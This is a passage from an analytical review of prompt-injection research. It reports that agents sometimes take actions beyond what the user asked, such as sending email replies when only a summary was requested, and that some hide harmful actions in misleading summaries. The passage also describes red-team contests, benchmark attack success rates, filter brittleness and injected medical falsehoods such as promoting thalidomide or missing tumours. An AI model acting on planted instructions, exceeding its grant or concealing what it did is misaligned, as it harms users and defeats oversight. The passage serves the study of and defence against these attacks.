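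A model can also refuse a harmful request in words while making a tool call to carry it out. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models harmful requests and a tool for fetching relevant web pages. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the tool calls they made for these requests. The researchers then trained models to refuse such requests in plain text. Those that could still use the tool normally made fewer harmful calls after this training, but did not stop making them. Safety training on text therefore carries over to tool use only in part, and more in some models than in others.

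Adding documents to a model's input can also make attacks less effective. An and colleagues used two automated methods to find text that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions without any documents in its input. Most of these adversarial prompts stopped working once the researchers added documents. Optimising the prompts with documents present improved the attacks, but changing a query's wording also changed which documents the search returned, and success fell again. Attack text that depends on an exact sequence of tokens is fragile when the attacker can't predict the rest of the input. The researchers tested only these two methods and two models, and the drop was smaller for Mistral, the less safe model.

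None of these retrieval experiments included a planted instruction, and in all of them the user asked for something harmful. They show that refusals can already be weaker in the setting where indirect injections arrive, but not how much an injection adds to this effect or how a model responds when the user's request is harmless.

### Finishing the task

Models balance helpfulness against caution in any conversation, but an agent that has already begun a task may have an additional reason to finish it. Nawal and colleagues tested for this effect in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. In the standard setup, a model received a harmful request, fetched a page and answered, all in one turn. In the other setup, the model first fetched the page in response to a neutral request and received the harmful request in the next turn. Both setups used the same tool and page.

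Separating the steps lowered the average harm score from 2.66 to 2.44, and seven of the eight models improved. The researchers call the difference commitment bias, meaning that a model becomes less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has acted on it by fetching a page. To check whether the extra turn simply gave the model another chance to refuse, they added an unrelated turn instead. This produced only about a third of the improvement, so the timing of the fetch seems to matter by itself.

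The effect is small, roughly a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. It was weaker in most of the closed models tested and was reversed in DeepSeek-V3. Commitment also describes the behaviour without explaining its mechanism. A model might continue because its training data rarely shows refusals after a successful tool call, which would be another case of mismatched generalisation. The controls by Wei and colleagues are stronger evidence that instruction-following can displace a refusal, but they used instructions written for that purpose, and ordinary tasks exert less pressure.

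Being in the middle of a task can also protect a model from injection. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) distinguishes principled rejection, in which an agent explicitly declines a planted instruction, from incidental bypass, in which the agent never acts on the instruction because it is so unrelated to the current task. Both count as resistance in an ordinary test. An attacker could overcome incidental bypass by planting an instruction that fits the task, so a low attack success rate in the middle of a task may not mean that the agent's refusals are strong.

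### Instructions that look harmless

Some planted instructions, such as the one to leave the side effects out of a drug summary, contain nothing that a model has learned to refuse. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal is the wrong tool for many agents. The harm in abuse or a dangerous recipe lies in the text, so withholding the text prevents it. An action such as deleting an account may be routine or disastrous depending on who authorised it. They write auth(a) for the authority that an action uses and A for the authority that the user granted, and call an action excessive when

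$$\text{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A,$$

that is, when it uses authority outside the grant. They conclude that training cannot solve the problem because A does not appear in the model's input.

That last step is too strong, because users and developers often state what an agent may do, and a model can read those statements. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested whether a model applies them. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the reader's email assistant already had authority to act, and in the other it made a neutral request. Neither version used the wording of a typical injection. An assistant running on Llama-3.3-70B received each email with a user request either to read and summarise it or to reply to it.

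When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should have sent nothing, but it replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. The false claim of authority therefore made only a small difference. The larger failure was that the assistant often did more than the user asked. SecAlign-70B, a version trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively. Yet both models sent nothing in response to 4,300 more conventional injections. They had learned to resist instructions that resembled attacks, but this did not help them judge whether an ordinary-looking request was appropriate.

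Programs built to detect injections had the same difficulty. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave two of them only the emails and asked them to separate false claims of authority from neutral requests. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was hard because the emails alone do not show what the user had authorised, but any detector that reads only incoming mail lacks the same information.

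The researchers use this to argue that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose an email asks an assistant to pay a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should probably act on the claim if it is true, but the same sentence is an attack if it is false. A rule that ignores all such claims will reject real approvals, but accepting them all would let forgeries through. The argument is informal and assumes that the assistant cannot check the claim. An assistant that could ask the head of department would avoid this problem, though asking would cause some delay.

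There is therefore good evidence that the harm of actions and misleading summaries depends on context. This dependence explains much less about abuse or malware, which models would normally refuse to produce. It also limits what better recognition of sources could achieve, because a model that always knew an email came from a stranger would still have to decide which of the stranger's requests were reasonable.

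### What the filters see

A filter that reads only the user's message will miss an instruction in a web page. Showing the filter the documents as well seems to be the remedy. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal and colleagues tested several arrangements with Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter. When it read only the web pages, it left 75% of them unflagged, including most of those that directly supported a harmful request, possibly because little in a page looks dangerous until someone asks a particular question about it.

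The filter did much better when it was given the harmful request and the page together. It stopped 86.1% of these pairs and none of 488 harmless pairs. When the researchers kept the same pages but replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise, the rate fell to 35.0%, so the filter had been responding mostly to the request. The user's request in an indirect injection is usually innocent, so the lower figure is closer to what a developer should expect, although these pages contained no planted instructions and summarising many of them would have been harmless.

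Adding documents can also spoil judgements that a filter would otherwise get right. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, gave five models acting as filters 6,795 harmful requests, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages. They measured the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changed:

$$\text{FR} = \frac{|\{x : g(x) \neq g(x_{\text{RAG}})\}|}{|\text{Dataset}|}$$

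Here g is the filter's verdict, x is the request alone, and x_RAG is the request with the passages added. For filters that screened the input, the average flip rate was 10.9%, and 72% of the flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. For filters that screened the output, adding the passages changed the verdict on the same answer in 8.4% of cases. People checked 150 of those changes and found 64% were for the worse.

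A single passage caused most of the disruption, and further passages added little. Random passages disrupted most of the output filters somewhat less than relevant ones did, but Llama Guard 4, the least stable input filter, changed its verdicts more often with random passages. The filters are language models too, and extra text can affect their verdicts as it affects the models they protect. If developers leave the documents out of the filter's input, it can't check them for planted instructions, but including them makes the filter less reliable at catching harmful requests that it recognises without them.

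## How much easier does injection make it?

Ordinary documents can weaken a model's refusals without anyone intending it. To find out how much a deliberate attacker gains, researchers usually measure the attack success rate, or successes divided by attempts. An attacker who fails can usually try again, so the number of tries matters as much as the rate. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance of at least one success in k tries is then

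$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each try has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. A company could truthfully publish any of those three numbers for the same model. The calculation assumes that tries are independent, which they seldom are in practice, so it is only a reference point.

Two of the largest public sets of figures come from contests run by Gray Swan AI, a company that pays people to attack AI systems.

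### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked agents running on 22 models, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools, without knowing which model they were facing.

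Each scenario gave the agent some rules and gave the entrants one harmful result to aim for. The results fell into four categories:

- Confidentiality breaches, as when a medical clerk's assistant shows one patient another patient's records.
- Conflicting objectives, where the agent takes on a goal that its rules forbid. One agent had to sell insulin at no more than $35 a vial, and entrants tried to make it charge $350.
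- Prohibited content, such as malicious code, scams and copyrighted text.
- Prohibited actions, which the agent carries out with its tools.

Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (3.4%) worked. The published rates are higher because Zou and colleagues divided successes by user sessions, each of which could presumably contain several attempts.

| Category | Direct | Indirect | All | Indirect ÷ direct |
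|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality breaches | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% | 3.8 |
| Conflicting objectives | 7.0% | none | 7.0% | – |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% | 3.3 |
| Prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% | 8.8 |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% | 4.8 |

Overall, indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones. The advantage was largest for actions and smallest for content. This may be because a request for a scam looks objectionable wherever it appears, so a model may refuse it even when it comes from a document. But a request to change file permissions looks like routine work, and whether it is harmful depends on who wanted it.

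Every model broke its rules repeatedly in every scenario, which the averages don't show. Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one query per scenario, and most approached 100% with ten.

Some attacks were also easy to reuse. An attacker could insert almost any request into one template, which succeeded in 58% of the scenarios tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% of those on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

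### Are the two columns comparable?

The contest was not a controlled experiment. Entrants chose what to attack and earned money for both speed and the number of successes, so they had an incentive to look for weak agents and reuse whatever worked. If the best attackers preferred planted text, the numbers in the indirect column would be higher even if the channel made no difference.

The tasks may differ too. Zou and colleagues encouraged both kinds of attack in all scenarios, but in their published examples the medical clerk and the insulin seller are both labelled as direct. If most scenarios had a single label, the two columns largely cover different tasks. A direct attacker had to argue with an agent whose rules forbade exactly what the attacker wanted, as with the price of insulin, while an agent reading a log file may have had no rule about the action requested in the file.

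A higher success rate per session for indirect attacks could also arise because people made more attempts per session, without any single attempt being more likely to succeed. Zou and colleagues do not report the number of attempts per session for each type of attack.

The empty cell in the table matters less than it seems to. Direct attacks on conflicting objectives succeeded 7.0% of the time, above the direct average of 5.7%, so leaving that category out would lower the direct average and widen the gap.

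Indirect attacks probably do work better than direct ones, since they did at least three times better in all three categories that included both. The size of the advantage is much less certain. A good estimate would need the same attackers to seek the same harmful output from the same models, changing only the channel.

### The 2026 competition

Gray Swan's next large contest excluded direct attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic had proposed the contest, and staff from several AI companies helped design it, but entrants again did not know which model they were attacking.

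This time an attack had to stay hidden as well as succeed. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a message about a contract deadline and a marketing email whose text the attacker controls. The attacker has to make the assistant mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of its summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline. The summary is part of the harmful output, because it wrongly implies that nothing else in the inbox was urgent.

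Requiring concealment lowered the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those runs also met the conditions on the final reply, which gives the published success rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of the runs with a harmful action met those conditions. Its published rate of 0.5% therefore implies that it carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini was about eight times as vulnerable as Opus when measured by harmful actions alone, and seventeen times as vulnerable when measured by the published rates.

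The success rates of 27.1% for indirect attacks in the 2025 contest and 3.2% on average in the 2026 contest don't show that injection became eight times harder in a year, because they were calculated differently. For the 2026 figure, Dziemian and colleagues divided by all attempts, including those that entrants never sent for judging. Of the 67,634 attempts that were judged, 12.8% succeeded. The 2025 contest, with direct and indirect attacks combined, had success rates of 3.4% per attempt and 12.7% per session. The close match between the two contests is probably a coincidence, but in both, the choice of denominator changes the success rate about fourfold.

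Other differences could have raised or lowered the rates. The 2026 models were newer, and most ran without extended thinking, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. The organisers asked companies to switch off any filters. Entrants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew the exact tool call they needed, which real attackers usually would not. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That seems right for this group of attackers, though a more skilled group could do better.

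### Newer models and repeated tries

Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its contests into a benchmark that developers use in their system cards. The July 2026 version had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single try and 2.0% of the time within 15 tries. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%, so a single try against Sol was more likely to work than 15 tries against Opus 5.

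In September, Gray Swan's enlarged version had 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports rates of 0.1% and 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Among models from other companies, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best in September, at 9.2% within 15 tries, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has since released a successor to Claude Fable 5.1, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

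The last column below applies the formula for independent tries to each model's single-try rate.

| Model | Version of benchmark | One try | Within 15 tries | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
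| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

All the measured figures are lower than independent tries would give. For the most robust models, rounding could explain most of the gap. If the true rate for Opus 5 in July was 0.15%, which rounds to 0.2%, fifteen independent tries would give 2.2%, close to the reported 2.0%. Fable 5.1's result comes from five successes in 7,124 runs, a rate of 0.07%. Fifteen independent tries at that rate would give almost exactly the reported 1.0%.

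Rounding can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which probably arises because some cases are quite easy to attack and others nearly impossible. Suppose each try had a 14% chance of success in 22% of cases and no chance in the rest. The success rate would be about 3.1% on a single try and about 20% within fifteen tries, as reported. This is only one pattern that fits the numbers, but any such variation between cases makes repeated tries less productive than the formula predicts.

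The clustering is clearer in longer runs. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan's strong attacks succeeded on 4.7% of single tries against Opus 4.5, 33.6% of the time within ten tries and 63% within a hundred. If the tries were independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. Attacks still failed in more than a third of cases after a hundred tries, so persistence alone has limits. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders, although an attacker who can choose the target will look for the easy cases.

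Comparing models from different companies requires more care than comparing models from the same company. In both versions of the benchmark, the Claude models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic built specifically against injection. The other models ran as their makers offer them to the public, possibly with such safeguards, so the comparison may favor Anthropic's competitors.

Other published scores don't allow even this comparison. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reports robustness to known attacks delivered through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Unlike an attack success rate, a higher score is better, and the test covers only attacks through connectors.

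### Coding, browsing and computer use

The same model can be much more vulnerable to prompt injection in one kind of work than in another. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the model used a graphical interface, with a screen, mouse and keyboard, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

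In the 2026 contest, attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as email and shopping services (4.82%), followed by agents that operated a computer through its screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from records of real coding sessions, and they suggest that these scenarios may have looked more like the models' safety training. If so, the low coding rate is partly a result of how the test was built. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the most vulnerable in computer use, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with the 3.13% average.

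For its September tests of coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. Shade made 200 attempts in each scenario. The browsing test made ten attempts in each scenario, using attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The table gives the share of attempts that worked, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. All the models used extended thinking and ran without injection-specific safeguards.

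| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 2.64% (10 of 110) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 2.50% (6 of 14) | 6.04% (18 of 110) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 2.09% (7 of 110) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.28% (2 of 110) |

The number of scenarios in which an attack eventually succeeds is often more useful than the percentage of attempts that succeed. In coding, Opus 5 resisted more than 97% of attempts, yet Shade eventually succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios.

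Fable 5.1 looks most vulnerable to attacks in coding here, but on the September benchmark it was most vulnerable in computer use. Computer-use attacks on that benchmark succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 tries, compared with 0.3% for coding. A separate safety measure explains much of this difference. When a filter detects content related to hacking or biology, Anthropic's system passes the request to an older model, often Claude Opus 4.8. In Shade's coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. All the successful attacks were on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none were on the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

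A filter meant to prevent one kind of harm had therefore made another more likely. The same effect probably explains most of the rise in Opus 5's coding result from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, when Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the requests with valid responses. The September figure is closer to what a user would experience, since users get the whole system, but the July figure is better evidence about Opus 5 itself.

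### Compared with simply asking

None of these tests includes a control in which a user openly makes the same harmful request, so the figures don't measure how much injection adds. The experiment by Ye and colleagues comes closest, because imitation reasoning raised success to 61% on requests that the models had nearly always refused. That gain is very large, but the researchers had designed the attack around a weakness they already suspected.

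For actions, by contrast, a rough comparison using Anthropic's September card suggests that injection works less often than asking openly. Testers openly asked Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, to carry out 112 harmful computer tasks, such as unauthorised surveillance. It failed to refuse 14.3% of the time. Shade's planted instructions worked on Fable 5.1 in 0.07% of attempts at computer use, about one two-hundredth as often. The ratio means little, because the tasks were different and failing to refuse a task is not the same as completing it. But a gap this large suggests that the model gives much less weight to instructions in the material it reads than to instructions from its user.

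A user who wants a harmful action from this model may succeed more often by asking openly than by planting an instruction. An outsider can't ask, because the assistant belongs to somebody else. Without injection the outsider has no chance of success, so even a method that rarely works improves their odds.

### Who decides that an attack worked?

A success rate also depends on the judge. In the 2025 contest, an automated judge made the first decision, and human experts handled appeals that needed detailed review. Entrants had no reason to appeal when the judge wrongly accepted an attack, so appeals would tend to correct only wrongful rejections. Zou and colleagues used a stricter automated judge to select attacks for their benchmark, which suggests they did not consider every recorded success clear-cut.

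Dziemian and colleagues used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call. A language model then read the agent's final turn, without seeing the planted text, and scored it from 0 to 10 on conditions such as concealment. An attack had to score above 7 on every condition to pass. The researchers chose that threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data, so a different threshold could have given different rates. Thirty-two of the 41 scenarios used both judges, seven used only the program, and two used only the language model.

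The two judges can disagree about the same run without either being wrong, since an agent may carry out the harmful action and then tell the user about it. Actual mistakes are a bigger problem when success is rare. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that a judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. The measured rate is then

$$m = ps + (1-p)f.$$

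If the true success rate is 0.5%, and a judge accepts 90% of real successes and 1% of failures, the measured rate would be about 1.4%, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes would be mistakes. The judge would be excellent by most standards but useless for ranking the best models.

A program that looks for a particular tool call should make very few mistakes of this kind, so the low rates for actions are fairly credible. Researchers need people or language models to judge whether a paragraph is demeaning or a summary misleads its reader, because no simple program can, and the language models' verdicts can be unstable. When She and colleagues added harmless passages, 8.4% of output-filter verdicts changed, which is higher than many of the success rates in dispute. The evidence on harmful text is therefore weaker than the evidence on harmful actions, even though text makes up most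 of the outputs that developers train models to refuse.

Repeating an attack can also change the result. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. The success rate on the second run was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models. The contest was so large that testing each attack more than once was impractical, so a recorded success may have been luck, and some recorded failures would have worked on another run.

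Finally, the rate counts every success equally, so a single attack that emptied a bank account would raise it as little as a minor one would. Anthropic checked the successful attacks from its browsing test by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

### Fixed attacks and stronger attackers

Most benchmarks reuse attacks that worked on earlier models. Developers can train new models to resist those kinds of attack, so scores improve whether or not the models can resist new ones. Anthropic stopped reporting results on the 2025 contest's benchmark because its models had been at or near the top score for several releases. About a year earlier, one query had been enough to make models break the rules in at least a fifth of the scenarios.

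The choice of attacks can also favour strong models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest on all 13 contest models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, while those that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. Only 2.5% of the whole collection worked on Opus, but very few attacks in the collection came from people who had found a way past it. Anthropic now reports benchmark results only for models that were not targets in the contests. This avoids penalising a model for attacks written against it, but it also means that the reported models face attacks designed for other models.

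New attacks can change a score quickly. Opus 5's rate within 15 tries rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The September test also used the filters that hand requests to older models, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. Its success rate against Opus 5 was 90.93%, compared with 2.68% for the earlier version, and it succeeded at least once in every scenario. Against Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 0.3% to 19.47%. Opus 5 had been more robust than Fable 5 against the earlier version but was slightly less robust against this one. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 56.87% of the time, but again every success came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered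 directly led to a successful attack.

The test conditions strongly favoured the attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios used in the test, though against earlier models, and gave it 200 attempts at each. A real attacker seldom knows exactly how a target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. The 90.93% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a hidden instruction on an ordinary web page would work.

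The 0.2% is a poor forecast too, and even a rate that low would matter at scale. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes at almost no cost, and at 0.2% per inbox, two would succeed on average. If the results are correlated, the average is still two, but most such mailings could fail completely while a few succeed many times.

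## How does injection lead models to state falsehoods?

A false statement is weaker evidence of prompt injection than a leaked file. An agent that sends a stranger a private file has almost certainly followed a planted instruction, because agents seldom do that on their own. Models often make factual errors, however, so a study of injected falsehoods also has to count the errors that the same model makes without injection.

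The normal error rate depends heavily on the task. It is easy to measure in code, because a software package (ready-made code that a program can load) either exists or doesn't. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined almost 40,000 outputs from each of five models and found that 3.63% to 5.02% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. The best model in a comparable 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%, so the lowest error rate had hardly changed.

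OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, covers ordinary conversations in which ChatGPT could search the web. GPT-5 with thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong, compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of GPT-5's responses and 20.6% of GPT-4o's. These figures are rough because a language model did the grading, and it agreed with human assessors only 75% of the time, according to Elite Content Marketer's *AI hallucination statistics*.

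Errors are much more common when a model has to answer from memory. Elite Content Marketer also gives Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 5 on a test without web search or other tools. The model answered 46.9% of the questions correctly and 26.5% incorrectly, and declined the rest. How often a model declines can affect its error rate more than how much it knows. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, o4-mini gets 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 22% right and 26% wrong because it declines about half of them. OpenAI partly blames rankings that reward accuracy alone, which makes guessing worthwhile. Newer models don't always guess less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that it declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

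An attacker can choose a falsehood and have a trusted assistant deliver it, whereas accidental errors occur where the model's knowledge is weak. Greshake and colleagues did not report success rates for their Bing Chat demonstrations. Researchers have since measured some success rates in medicine, where a false answer can injure the person who believes it.

Chatbots also answer medical questions poorly without injection. In February 2025, researchers put health questions to five popular chatbots. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports that two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic. That overestimates the rate for everyday questions, because the researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, as CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains.

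### Medical advice altered on its way to the model

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and chatbots, with and without injection. Each of their 12 scenarios had six turns. The patient described a complaint and then asked for treatment, the model made its main recommendation in the fourth turn, and the patient then asked about safety. In the injected version, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's request for treatment before the model received it. The instructions promoted a particular substance, ranging from fairly mild ones, such as red ginseng for diabetes, to extremely dangerous ones, such as thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

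The researchers ran every scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, for 108 conversations with injection and 108 without. The models recommended something unsafe in 102 of the injected conversations (94.4%) and in four of those without injection (3.7%). GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the unsafe advice in every injected conversation. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts.

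By the sixth turn, after the question about safety, the bad advice persisted in 75 of the 108 injected conversations. Injection didn't cause all of it. In the opioid scenarios, the models still gave inappropriate advice in 18 of 36 conversations with injection and in 10 of 36 control conversations without it.

In this experiment, a third party alters the patient's message before it reaches the chatbot, for instance through a malicious browser extension. The model receives the added text as part of that message and cannot distinguish it from what the patient wrote. This makes the attack harder to resist than a planted web page, but also harder to carry out, since the attacker must compromise the patient's browser or other software that handles the message. The 94.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a hidden sentence on a health website would work.

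Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of October 2025, with the hidden instructions placed before the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in five runs out of five, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four out of five. None of the three recommended it without injection. Five runs show that the attack can work, but they are too few to estimate precisely how often it does. A model that recommended the drug 55% of the time would still do so in all five runs in about one test in twenty, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05.

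### Developers who want false answers

Patients may also use a chatbot that someone has built to mislead them. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) gave five models a system prompt instructing them to answer health questions incorrectly, in a formal and scientific tone. They asked each model ten questions, twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta answered falsely every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of its 20 answers.

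The false answers included claims that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics. According to Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025), the answers gave invented citations to real medical journals, so a reader who recognized the journal might not have checked further.

Modi and colleagues also showed they could build a similar chatbot in OpenAI's GPT Store, where the public can find customised versions of ChatGPT. They searched the store for existing bots that seemed to spread health disinformation. RT Magazine's *AI chatbot safeguards fail to stop health disinformation* reports that publicly available bots gave disinformation 97% of the time. This figure apparently describes bots the researchers had picked out as suspicious, so it shows that such bots existed but not how common they were.

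The attacker here is the developer, who is entitled to write the system prompt. Nobody has overridden the developer's instructions, so by Damianakis and Psounis's definitions this is a jailbreak of the model company's rules and not really an injection. Training a model to rank the system prompt above planted text therefore does nothing against a malicious system prompt, and taken too far it could make the model more obedient to one. The model has to refuse the developer, or someone has to screen its output, as Modi and colleagues recommend.

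Model companies haven't entirely settled how far a developer may go in instructing a model to say false things. Role-play and fiction are ordinary uses of a system prompt, and both require some falsehood. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims it knew to be false when a system prompt instructed it to and it judged the harm to be low. It should judge vaccine myths too harmful to assert, but it might accept a small lie about a product.

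Users can also ask for disinformation. In November 2025, Modi, Alex and colleagues tested six consumer platforms with 90 prompts (*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, 2026). According to them, indirect requests framed as stories are especially likely to get past the safeguards. The user making such a request knows the answer is false, and the victims are the people who read it later.

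### Text hidden in medical images

A planted instruction can also be placed in an image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked four models to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope slides. They then added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, either in the text of the request, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before it.

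The table gives the share of cases in which each model failed to report the cancer.

| Model | Missed without injection | Missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The miss rates in the first column help an attacker, because a doctor who knows that GPT-4o overlooks about a fifth of obvious tumours has no particular reason to suspect sabotage when it overlooks another. They also mean that none of these models was fit to read scans unsupervised, so the experiment is better evidence about whether models follow instructions in hidden text than about the danger to patients at the time.

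Small or faint writing, which a person would probably not notice, worked about as well as large, clear writing against GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint writing was much less effective against the two Claude models, perhaps because they often failed to read it. Clusmann and colleagues also had a second copy of each model check the first one's answer and look for malicious content, but this didn't help. Adding instructions to behave ethically reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

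The attacker here is anyone who can access the image or the request before it gets to the model. Hospitals often receive scans from outside practices on a disc or through a server, and may send them on to an outside company that runs the model. Each transfer gives someone a chance to alter the file. Altering an image before it reaches the hospital is an ordinary indirect injection, much closer to planting a document than to the browser attack in the study by Lee and colleagues. The variant that puts the instruction in the request is equivalent to that browser attack.

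Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested the same idea on 100 clips of surgical video. The models' tasks included spotting bleeding or a forgotten sponge and judging the surgeon's skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% to 45% when the request contained injected text. The other three models began between 65% and 74% and fell to between 21% and 26%. Text overlaid on the video lowered accuracy most when it stayed on screen for a long time. When it appeared only briefly at the start or end, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points.

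### Search answers and recommendations

Product searches carry lower stakes than a cancer scan, but many more people have a motive to distort them. In December 2024 *The Guardian* tested ChatGPT's search feature, which was then open only to paying customers. heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search* describes how the testers built a fake page of camera reviews and asked ChatGPT about the camera. ChatGPT's answer agreed with the fake reviews on the page. But when the page combined negative reviews with a hidden instruction to judge the camera favourably, ChatGPT gave a positive assessment.

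The test is now dated. It involved one early version of one product, and there is no success rate to compare with later models. Its design is still useful because it included both a page that contained an order and a page that contained only false opinions, and both worked.

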